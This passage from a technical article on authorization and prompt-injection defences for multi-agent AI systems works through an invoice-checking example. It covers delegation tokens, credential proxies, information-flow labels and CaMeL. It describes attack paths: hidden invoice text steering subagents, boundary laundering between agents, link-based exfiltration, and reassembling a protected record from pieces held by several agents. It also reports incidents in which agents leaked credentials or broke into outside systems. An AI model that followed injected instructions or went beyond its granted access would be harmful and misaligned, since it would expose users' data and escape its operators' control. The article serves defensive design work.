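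This route requires two models to make a mistake. If each did so independently one time in ten, both would do so one time in a hundred. But the mistakes may not be independent. Lupinacci and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may be much more likely to follow an instruction when another agent passes it on. If the assistant always followed the extractor's report, the chance would remain one in ten.

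The developer therefore needs to limit the assistant as well. The assistant could be allowed only to start three subagents whose tools the operator has configured in advance. Ordinary code could also check the extractor's report before the assistant reads it, and require each unreadable invoice to be reported only by a file name from the original list and a fixed error code. The outsider could then not send the assistant a message through a free-text error field, and the assistant would have no shell to act on one.

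## Credentials, identity and records across a chain of delegation

Most of the limits on the notifier so far are inside the company's harness. The mail service that delivers its email is outside and has no access to the notifier's tool list, the argument check or the other subagents. It receives a request with a credential attached and sends the message if the credential permits it.

Suppose the harness lets the notifier email only the finance lead, but the notifier's credential can send email to anyone. The limit works only while every request goes through the harness. If an agent with `shell` finds the credential in a settings file, a program it starts can contact the mail service directly and email any address. If the credential were restricted to the finance lead's address, the mail service would refuse to send email to anyone else.

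### Whose identity a subagent uses

A developer has three main choices. A service account, in the second row, is an account that belongs to a program, not a person.

| The notifier | What it can reach | What the mail service's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows the user's login | Everything the user can reach | The user sent an email |
| Shares the assistant's service account | Everything that any of the assistant's jobs needs | The assistant's account sent an email |
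| Has its own identity, with the user's attached | Only what both of them may do | The notifier sent an email for the user |

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out letting an agent use a person's login because nobody can then distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. If the hostile invoice led the agent to send an email, the log would record the user as the sender.

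A service account avoids that, but its permissions don't reflect what each user may do. Suppose the account can read the ledgers of every subsidiary because some users need them. A user who may see only one ledger could ask the matcher about another, and the ledger service would allow the request, making the matcher a confused deputy. Michael Scott, head of information security at Immuta, points out in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that a log of a service account reading sensitive data doesn't show who authorized the access or why.

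With the third choice, the service can apply both sets of limits:

access = user's access ∩ subagent's grant

If the user can email anyone and the notifier can email only the finance lead, the permissions they share allow email only to the finance lead. Thakker recommends using these shared permissions when an agent does a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole business would run under its own identity alone, and an invoice check that starts automatically each month might do the same.

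The third choice requires an identity for a subagent that may exist for only four minutes. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, with exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials that software issues automatically. But if the assistant and its subagents all run inside one program, the platform may identify only that program. The harness then has to identify which subagent is calling, so the record is only as reliable as the harness.

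A new subagent also needs some credential before it can request others. Surapani and colleagues suggest that the first one should prove only which program is running. The subagent gets the authority to act after a server has checked the user, the policy and the requested call. Someone who stole the notifier's first credential couldn't send email with that credential alone.

### Exchanging one token for another

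Applications that access a user's account through OAuth present tokens issued by an authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can exchange one token for another. It distinguishes a subject token, which identifies the party the work is for, from an actor token, which identifies the party doing the work.

The notifier could get its token as follows:

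1. The user signs in, and the authorization server issues a token for the user.
2. The assistant presents that token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. It receives a token that names the user as subject and the assistant as actor.
3. When the matcher's list is ready, the harness presents this second token as the subject token and the notifier's credential as the actor token. It also specifies the mail service and the permission it wants.
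4. The authorization server checks both tokens and its policy on who may act for the user. The user's original token can help here by naming a party that is allowed to do so.
5. The server issues a token for the mail service that names the user, the notifier as current actor and the assistant as an earlier one.

If the request has no actor token, the result is impersonation. The new token names only the user, so the mail service's log looks the same as if the notifier had logged in as the user.

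Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token will carry fewer permissions than the original. Jones and colleagues mention a narrower token as one possible result, but leave the decision to the authorization server's policy. A careless request can also produce a broader token than intended. If the harness requests read and write permissions for both the ledger and the mail service in one token, it is asking for all four combinations, including writing to the ledger. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

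Under the standard, a service may base its decision on the subject and the current actor, but it must not consider earlier actors. If the notifier's token also names an assistant that the company has just suspended, the mail service can't refuse the token for that reason. The authorization server would have to refuse to issue it.

### The notifier's token

The notifier needs to send one message to one person within ten minutes. Its token might contain this:

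```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
  "sub": "user@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "notifier-0417",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-assistant" }
  },
  "iat": 1775034000,
  "exp": 1775034600,
  "jti": "march-check-email-1",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "send_email",
    "to": "finance-lead@company.example",
    "max_messages": 1
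  }]
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The next lines name the user, then the notifier as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside as the earlier actor. The two times are 600 seconds apart, so this token works from 9:00 to 9:10 UTC on 1 April 2026. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the notifier cannot change any of it unnoticed.

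An ordinary OAuth permission can't specify a recipient, so the last block uses Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that allows structured details. The company has to define fields such as `max_messages`, and the mail service or a gateway in front of it has to enforce them.

The recipient check has to cover copied and blind-copied addresses as well as the main one. To enforce the limit of one message, the mail service has to keep a record of used tokens, because a token doesn't contain a record of its own use. The service has to record the token's number (`jti`) as used in the same step as it accepts the message, or two requests with the same token that arrive together could both get through. If the connection fails just after delivery, the notifier won't receive confirmation and a second attempt will fail, so it needs a way to check whether the first email was sent.

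Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the program also signs each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Either way, the notifier's token is less tempting to steal because a thief could use it only to send one email to the finance lead.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

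With token exchange, the assistant has to contact the authorization server whenever it wants a narrower token. A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without asking anyone. The service that will check it keeps a secret key K and signs the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

HMAC combines a key and a text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the assistant holds this token and wants to limit it to the finance lead. It uses the current signature as the key for the new restriction, then does the same for the time limit:

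s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipient is the finance lead")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 9:10")

The assistant gives the notifier the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The mail service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result with s₂, and then check that the request meets both restrictions. The notifier can add a third restriction but can't remove the first two, because it would need s₀ to produce a valid signature without them.

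This enforces attenuation mathematically, provided the assistant passes on the narrowed token and not the original. The service also has to recognise every restriction in the token, and should refuse the request if it doesn't, since ignoring a restriction would widen the access the token grants.

Biscuit tokens are similar but use public-key signatures, so a service can check them without holding a secret key or contacting the issuer. Surapani and colleagues explain that a Biscuit token also contains rules in a logic language, and each block a holder adds can only reduce what the token allows.

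A chain of restrictions doesn't necessarily record who added each one. Surapani and colleagues describe Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, a proposal in which every agent signs the part it adds, so the same chain limits access and records how agents passed it down. They rate the evidence for the proposal as between a design argument and a prototype.

### A proxy that holds the credential

Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to an agent's credentials. Otherwise, hidden text in an invoice could cause the model to copy a token into its report. A proxy between the agent and the service can keep credentials away from the model. The notifier produces a `mail_send` call without a token. The proxy verifies which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived token for that call, attaches it and forwards the request. Thakker told Help Net Security that when an older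 service accepts only a permanent key, a proxy is the only way to keep that key out of the agent.

The proxy protects the credential from theft but not from misuse, because a hijacked agent can still ask the proxy to use it. Thakker lists four ways in which proxies go wrong, and all of them could affect the invoice check:

| What the proxy does | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Attaches a credential to any request | The extractor, which has no email permission, sends an email through the proxy |
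| Forwards the caller's token to the next service | Someone steals the token from a service along the way |
| Uses one credential for every agent | The mail service's log can't distinguish the notifier from the extractor |
| Keeps its secrets on the agent's machine | An agent with `shell` reads them |

In the first row, the proxy is the confused deputy. A hijacked agent that reaches the proxy can use every service available through it. Thakker therefore recommends that the proxy identify each agent separately, give each one only the access it needs, and restrict which destinations it can contact.

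### Withdrawing access from parent and child

According to Jones and colleagues, a token exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An implementation can pass a revocation on to the new token, but the standard doesn't require it. Suppose an administrator suspends the assistant at 9:04, while the notifier holds an exchanged token that lasts until 9:10. By default, the notifier could still send its email for another six minutes.

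Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. An agent can then use a withdrawn permission only until its token expires, though it could still send a harmful email in that time.

For faster revocation, the mail service can check with the authorization server before each call that the token is still active. This adds a delay, and the server has to keep a record that the notifier's token came from the assistant's. A proxy could keep that record instead and stop attaching credentials for every agent below the one that lost access.

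Macaroons make it easy to revoke a whole branch. If the service rejects the original identifier, every token derived from it stops working, including copies the service has never received. Revoking only the notifier's copy is harder because the assistant's token has the same identifier, so the copy would need a restriction that marks it as the notifier's.

A refresh token can undo all this because it lets its holder get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues say that an exchange doesn't normally produce one, but a server may issue one so that work can continue after the original credential expires. A subagent with a ten-minute job doesn't need a refresh token.

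Surapani and colleagues argue that access should end when the task ends, the user cancels, the model or prompt changes, or the system detects an injection. They found no mechanism that fully handles this. A token may still be unexpired dozens of steps into a job that has since changed, and revoking it doesn't deal with data that subagents have already stored or calls waiting to run. Thakker adds that revoking credentials doesn't remove instructions that a hijacked agent wrote into its memory or a shared settings file.

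### Who authorized the last action

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls with valid credentials that nobody can trace to a task a person authorized. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. If the survey is representative, they infer, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. That seems too strong, because the other 72% may include organisations that can trace actions in most of their environments.

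To trace the notifier's email, an investigator needs the user's request, the chain of agents, the arguments of the call, the decision at the enforcement point and the delivered message. These are probably in several logs. The authorization server records who received the token, the harness records what the notifier tried to do, and the mail service records what it delivered. Unless all three include the same task ID, the investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when 20 subagents are running at once.

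The logs also have to survive an agent that tries to alter them. One method is to include a code for the previous entry in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a function whose result, in practice, changes if any part of its input changes. Altering the fifth entry therefore changes its code and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the company should regularly store the latest one somewhere the agents can't write to.

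Even in a complete record, the signature on the notifier's token proves only that the authorization server issued a token naming the user, the assistant and the notifier. It doesn't prove that the assistant requested the delegation, because the assistant signed nothing. In the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Surapani and colleagues also review, each agent signs its own step, so anyone with the right public key can later verify the chain and confirm which keys signed each step.

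Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that the person understood and intended the final effect, which more cryptography can't provide. If the notifier reports $900 instead of $9,000, the record could prove that the user asked for an invoice check and that the notifier sent the figure. An investigator could trace the error to the fortieth invoice only if the log also showed which document each figure came from. Such a log would contain much confidential material, so it would need its own strict access limits.

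### Seven requirements for authorizing agents

Surapani and colleagues' five layers of principals correspond here to the user, the company, the assistant, the notifier and the mail service. In their scheme, legitimate authority starts with the user, and the company can prohibit things that the user requests. Everything further down should be traceable to the user and stay within what the user delegated. From this they derive seven requirements:

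| Requirement | For the notifier's email | What they find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The service can verify the whole chain | A way to do this across organisations |
| Explicit delegation | The token states the recipient, time and purpose | A shared vocabulary for describing tasks |
| Attenuation | The notifier gets no more than the assistant had | A way for the receiving service to verify narrowing across different frameworks |
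| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what agents learn by combining sources | Any mechanism that enforces such a limit |
| Temporal validity | Access ends if the user cancels the check | Expiry that follows the task, not only the clock |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent check can stop the message | A standard that sends every call through such a check |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can quietly alter the record | A way to join records from different organisations |

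Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanism, such as OAuth and sandboxing, against each of seven requirements. Two of the researchers rated the 70 combinations independently and initially disagreed on nine. Aggregation bounds was the only requirement for which no family rated better than "partial". The ratings cover only the literature the team reviewed, so a solution could exist elsewhere, and the team doesn't claim that the list of requirements is complete.

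They also applied the requirements to systems that companies can deploy now. Amazon's Bedrock Agents did fairly well on runtime enforcement, because every call goes through Amazon's permission system. It failed on attenuation, because when one Bedrock agent calls another, the second works under a role's permissions rather than a narrowed version of what the user delegated. MCP with OAuth also had no way to narrow access between agents.

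### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token exchange standard, has several drafts on agent authorization. An Internet-Draft is a working document that is valid for at most six months. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop it but has not approved it as a standard.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed furthest of the five below. It applies existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. Surapani and colleagues described it as an individual submission in August 2026, but by 9 September the IETF's page for the draft showed that the workload identity working group, WIMSE, had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own version.

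*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name the actor in different kinds of token and state its type. Each company would still decide whether that actor may act for the user. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) sets out how to narrow an agent's authority through token exchange. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines identity across organisations with evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), an earlier proposal for agents that act on a user's behalf, has expired.

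| Draft | Date of version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | 6 July 2026 | Adopted by WIMSE and replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims |
| McGuinness | 30 April 2026 | Expiry date 1 November 2026 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 6 July 2026 | Expiry date 7 January 2027 |
| Kumar | 30 August 2026 | Expiry date 3 March 2027 |
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | 25 August 2025 | Expired 26 February 2026 |

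The IETF is also considering a working group on how agents communicate. Participants at a July 2026 meeting supported forming the group but not its proposed scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Surapani and colleagues report that its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper in 2026 that identifies gaps in authentication, governance and proof of who did what, and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. The paper isn't a standard, so it gives companies no settled requirements.

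### A valid token for the wrong action

A common objection to all these mechanisms is that a valid token proves delegation but not that the action fits the task. The mail service can verify that the notifier may send one message to the finance lead before 9:10, but it cannot detect that a hostile invoice changed one of the amounts. Scott similarly told Help Net Security that an authenticated agent may still have no good reason to see the data it requests. He suggests asking vendors whether their product would prevent that access or only report it afterwards.

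One response is to include more details of the task in the token, as the notifier's token includes the recipient. Another IETF draft would add structured fields to tokens for the task's context and the agent's operational limits. But something has to translate the user's request into those fields. Kasselman and colleagues leave that step out of their draft, and Surapani and colleagues warn that it is circular if the model that needs the authority also writes the rules for it.

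A second reply is to check where the action came from. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that reads an invitation containing a hidden request to email salary details to an outsider. A checkpoint at the mail service receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it must either block all outside email or allow this message. A checkpoint in the orchestrator can trace the request to the invitation, but a call that bypasses the orchestrator also bypasses the check. They therefore recommend using both checkpoints.

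A person could also approve the exact message. The harness would calculate a code for the approved text, as in the log above, and the authorization server would put that code in the token. The mail service could then refuse any other text, so nobody could change the email after approval.

The objection still shows that managing an agent's identity isn't enough to make it safe. But that isn't a reason to issue broader tokens, because a narrow token leaves the agent fewer wrong actions to take. With the notifier's token, the agent can only get the contents of a single email wrong. A user who approves that email may not notice that $900 should be $9,000, so a check separate from the token has to compare the amount with the invoice.

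## What several narrow agents can do together

Suppose the extractor has only `file_read`, the matcher only `ledger_read` and the notifier only `mail_send`. Counting tools, each grant matches its job exactly. It is tempting to conclude that the whole system has least privilege too:

1. Each subagent holds only the access its job requires.
2. The system acts only through its subagents.
3. Therefore the system can do only what the task requires.

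The conclusion doesn't follow, because one subagent's output is another's input. The hostile invoice could use all three:

1. The extractor copies a hidden sentence from the invoice into the supplier column of its table.
2. The matcher reads the sentence, follows it, and adds every supplier's bank details from the ledger to its list, along with an outside address.
3. The notifier reads the list and emails it to that address.

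Each subagent calls only the tools it was granted, but together the three have the same authority over the ledger as a single agent with all three tools. Dividing the work still makes the attack harder, but someone reviewing each grant on its own would find nothing to remove. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) makes the general point that a harmless source and a harmless destination can combine into a transfer of protected data.

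### Breaking the path

A developer can break this path at several points:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipient for the notifier | Email to the outsider | The notifier can't write to anyone else, and someone has to update the address when the finance lead changes |
| Typed fields in the extractor's table | A sentence reaching the matcher | New suppliers and unusual terms go to a person |
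| A template for the matcher's list, with only invoice numbers and amounts | Bank details or instructions reaching the notifier | The finance lead gets no explanation of a discrepancy |
| Ordinary code for the matching | A model reading invoice text and the ledger together | Code misses matches that need judgment, such as one payment split across two entries |

Fixing the recipient is the least disruptive restriction here, because the user named only one. Limiting network access is a poor substitute. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can send data out in a plausible message.

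An agent that can email only a fixed recipient can still expose data to others. Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent can leak data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. An email to the finance lead could contain a link with bank details in its URL, and clicking the link would send those details to the outsider's server. Limiting emails to plain text without links would prevent this leak.

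These limits make the system less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers who acknowledge that their restrictions stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". That matters little for a monthly invoice check, but much more for a general assistant.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three can trick it into fetching the data and sending it out.

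Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three powers within a session. Meta defines the third power more broadly than Willison does, to include changing anything as well as communicating. If a task needs all three in the same context window, the agent must be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check.

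Giving up any of the three restricts the agent. In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant can let it read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or require a known recipient or human approval for each message it sends. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

It isn't clear whether the rule applies to each agent or to the whole system. Willison writes about tools combined in one agent, and Meta about a session. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* covers guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that no single component should hold all three powers. The invoice check passes every version if we consider tools alone, because the extractor reads untrusted text, the matcher reads private data and the notifier communicates.

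But the notifier also reads a list derived from both the invoices and the ledger. If the rule takes the source of text into account, the notifier has all three powers. A ban like Noyan's wouldn't detect this, because it applies to the permissions of a single agent.

The rule therefore has to apply to paths through the system. Meta's explanation supports this reading, since Meta tells developers to stop an attack from completing the path from untrusted input, through private data, to an outside action. A subagent's fresh context gives no protection if its task message contains the hostile text. In a demonstration Willison describes, a poisoned web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect a user's credentials and send them out through a browser subagent.

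### Separation of duties

Having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it works because the second person can refuse and has independent grounds for deciding. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same idea for computers, in the form of a mechanism that needs "two keys to unlock it". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage.

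Dividing the invoice check among three subagents doesn't provide separation of duties, because each works on what the previous one produced and none has to approve another's work. Adding an approver that reads only the matcher's list would help little, because it would read the same hostile sentence and might run on the same model. Code that compares the recipient with the user's original request would be a better second check, because the invoice can't influence it.

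### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them over to anything derived from that data, and checks them before an action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for agents called FIDES. Its labels can record who may read a piece of data and who could have influenced it. When an agent combines x and y, the labels combine too:

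readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose the user and the finance lead are allowed to read both the fortieth invoice and the ledger, the supplier only the invoice, and an auditor only the ledger. Then only the user and the finance lead are allowed to read a list derived from both. The list is also untrusted, because the supplier could have influenced it.

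Before `mail_send` runs, the harness can make two checks. A reader check tests whether every recipient is allowed to read the contents, so it would refuse the outsider and permit the finance lead. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits where an injected instruction can send data. An integrity check tests whether untrusted data influenced the call itself.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet tell precisely which inputs influenced a model's output, so the output has to take the labels of everything in the model's context. A single invoice would make all the matcher's later output untrusted, and the integrity check could then block legitimate work.

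FIDES avoids some of this by hiding data from the model. The harness stores an untrusted result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If the model needs something from the contents, a separate model without tools extracts it in a fixed format. The format becomes part of the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a policy might accept it where it would refuse free text. A ten-digit amount carries about 33 bits, too few to encode a persuasive sentence.

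With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Using GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under enforcement. With the policy checks switched off, hiding data reduced task completion by 6.3%, and attacks could succeed again. FIDES doesn't cover indirect flows. For example, if the notifier sends email only when it finds a discrepancy, anyone who can see that an email was sent learns something about the ledger.

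### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the planning model can see any outside data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers.
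3. To process untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

For the invoice check, the program might look like this:

```
invoices = read_files(march_invoice_paths)
table = quarantined_model("Extract supplier, date, amount", invoices)
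ledger = ledger_read("March")
differences = compare(table, ledger)
mail_send(to=finance_lead, body=differences)
```

Hidden text can change the values in `table`, but it can't add a line to the program. An earlier design by Willison, the Dual LLM pattern, had the same separation but didn't tag values with their source. If the program had to find the recipient's address in an email, hidden text could replace it with the attacker's. CaMeL's interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted source, so it can prompt the user for approval before sending to an unfamiliar one.

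*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But Ji and colleagues showed that this protection depends on the policies, using an attack that substituted an identity number within a fixed plan.

Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and users may tire of the questions they generate. The privileged model also has to plan for data it hasn't seen. If an invoice mentions a credit note, an ordinary agent can look for it, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step.

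### Secure agents in an insecure system

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether CaMeL still protects a system when agents call other agents. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and gave each its own CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A malicious database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

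The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the notification agent's task message. The notification agent's privileged model treated that message as its user's request and wrote a plan that included emailing the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

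They also prove that the problem is general. Assume that any agent can return a tool's result and can use one result in a later call. Take an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data:

- If the agent has a child, it can put the data into the child's task message.
- If it has a parent, it can return the data, and the parent can put it into the agent's next task message.

Any system with at least two agents and such a tool therefore has at least one user request that exposes it. The proof doesn't show that every request does, so a developer who allows only a few fixed requests might avoid the vulnerable ones.

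Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits the task message in two:

```
notifier(
    message="Email the provided list to the finance lead.",
    variables={"list": differences}
)
```

The notifier's privileged model receives the message and can refer to the list by name, but can't read the list's contents. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, and the tags stay attached to the variables.

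Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. They made 949 attack attempts against each model in each arrangement:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

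Multi-CaMeL's advantage over separate CaMeLs comes from about nine attacks out of 4,745, although all nine used boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about this weakness would probably target it more often. The researchers also warn that GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance to stronger ones.

The loss in task success is clearer. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Some tasks failed because a subagent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as data for a different period. The parent had already written its program and carried on. In the invoice check, a matcher could return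 February's entries without the assistant noticing.

Multi-CaMeL covers only trees of agents that communicate through calls and replies. It also inherits a gap from CaMeL, whose interpreter can mark a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

Other designs let subagents do more after reading untrusted data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent that has read such data can still make tool calls that pass label checks. It then returns a labelled result that the parent can hold without becoming untrusted. *APPA* (2026) gives a standard agent temporary child branches that collect restrictive labels and return results in a limited format. It reports 64.2% to 91% utility and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. *SafeFlow* (2026) also carries labels across agents, but its protection depends partly on a model's judgment.

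### Labels that spread too far

If nothing removes labels, they accumulate. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many others ended up with a sensitive label.

With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls labelled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator than when the agents were connected directly. The invoice check uses the central layout, since every result passes through the assistant. If the extractor's table went directly to the matcher, the assistant wouldn't pick up the table's label.

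Grouping sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. No layout eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. The typed table is one possible way. For example, a developer could decide that a supplier's name chosen from an approved list no longer counts as untrusted text, though the name could still be wrong.

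### Small reads that add up

A limit on each call doesn't limit the total. If the ledger has 4,000 entries and each matcher may read 100, an orchestrator that creates 40 matchers could collect the entire ledger. The enforcement point would have to count distinct entries across all the agents working on the same task:

|E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| ≤ L

Here Eᵢ is the set of entries that agent i has read, and L is the limit. The count must be kept after a subagent ends, or its replacement would start from zero. Choosing L is difficult because a limit that suits March may stop the year-end check.

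Counting entries also may not show what they reveal together. The total pay of five people and the total pay of four of them may each be permitted, but subtracting the second from the first gives the fifth person's pay. Both problems fall under what Surapani and colleagues call aggregation bounds.

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler case in which several agents each hold part of a protected record. For example, if the access code is "1234", one agent has "12" and another has "34". Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden uses, while checking the pieces together let through none. Both checks allowed 459 of 480 legitimate uses.

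The researchers built these cases so that every piece would pass on its own, which means the figures don't show how common the problem is. When models wrote the messages themselves, a forbidden record was reassembled in only 3 of 60 pairs of tests. The combined check can also fail, because it has to recognise what the pieces form. When Zhang and colleagues spread records across as many agents as possible, it couldn't identify 19 of 168, and their system let unidentified uses proceed. Blocking those uses would also have blocked some legitimate work.

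### Shared files and message boards

Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody set up for that purpose. If the extractor had `file_write` and the matcher could read the same folder, the extractor could leave a note that bypassed the typed table. A temporary folder, a calendar or a shared memory file could work the same way, and inherited memory can also carry text between agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another during the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

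Hegelich and colleagues tested a defence that records where the contents of shared files came from. They compared it with two other defences on 12 multi-step attacks and 12 legitimate workflows. A policy that checked each action separately missed 4 of the 12 attacks, even though the researchers gave it ideal rules. A crude lock that restricted the agent after any contact with untrusted data blocked 10 of the 12 legitimate workflows. Their own system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate workflows. The test was small, the system's designers built it, and several of them work for the company behind the system.

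For a short task, removing the channels between subagents is probably easier than monitoring them. The three invoice subagents don't need a common folder, so the harness can give each one an empty workspace and delete it afterwards. This stops them from leaving files for one another, but it also stops them from sharing useful ones, such as a list of suppliers' alternative names. Giving each subagent a read-only copy of that list would be a reasonable compromise.

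### Misuse within scope

The attacks described so far send data somewhere the task doesn't require, so a better limit could block them and still let the work continue. In misuse within scope, an agent causes harm using only the access its task needs, so removing that access would make the task impossible.

For example, if the extractor falsely reports $900 for a $9,000 invoice and the ledger shows that the supplier agreed to charge $900, the matcher finds no discrepancy. The notifier then has nothing to report about that invoice, and the company may pay the full $9,000. Labelling the false amount as untrusted doesn't solve this, because the other 39 amounts have the same label and blocking them all would end the check.

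*MasDrift* studies a different problem, in which ordinary agents weaken or drop a user's restriction as they hand work over, with no attacker involved. If the user asks only for a draft, the harness can stop the notifier from sending it by withholding `mail_send` until the user approves.

Separation of duties can help with the false amount. Text-recognition software that doesn't follow instructions could read each invoice independently, and code could compare its figure with the extractor's and send the invoice to a person if the two differ. The company would have to process every invoice twice and deal with false alarms from bad scans, but the hidden text alone could no longer conceal the overcharge.
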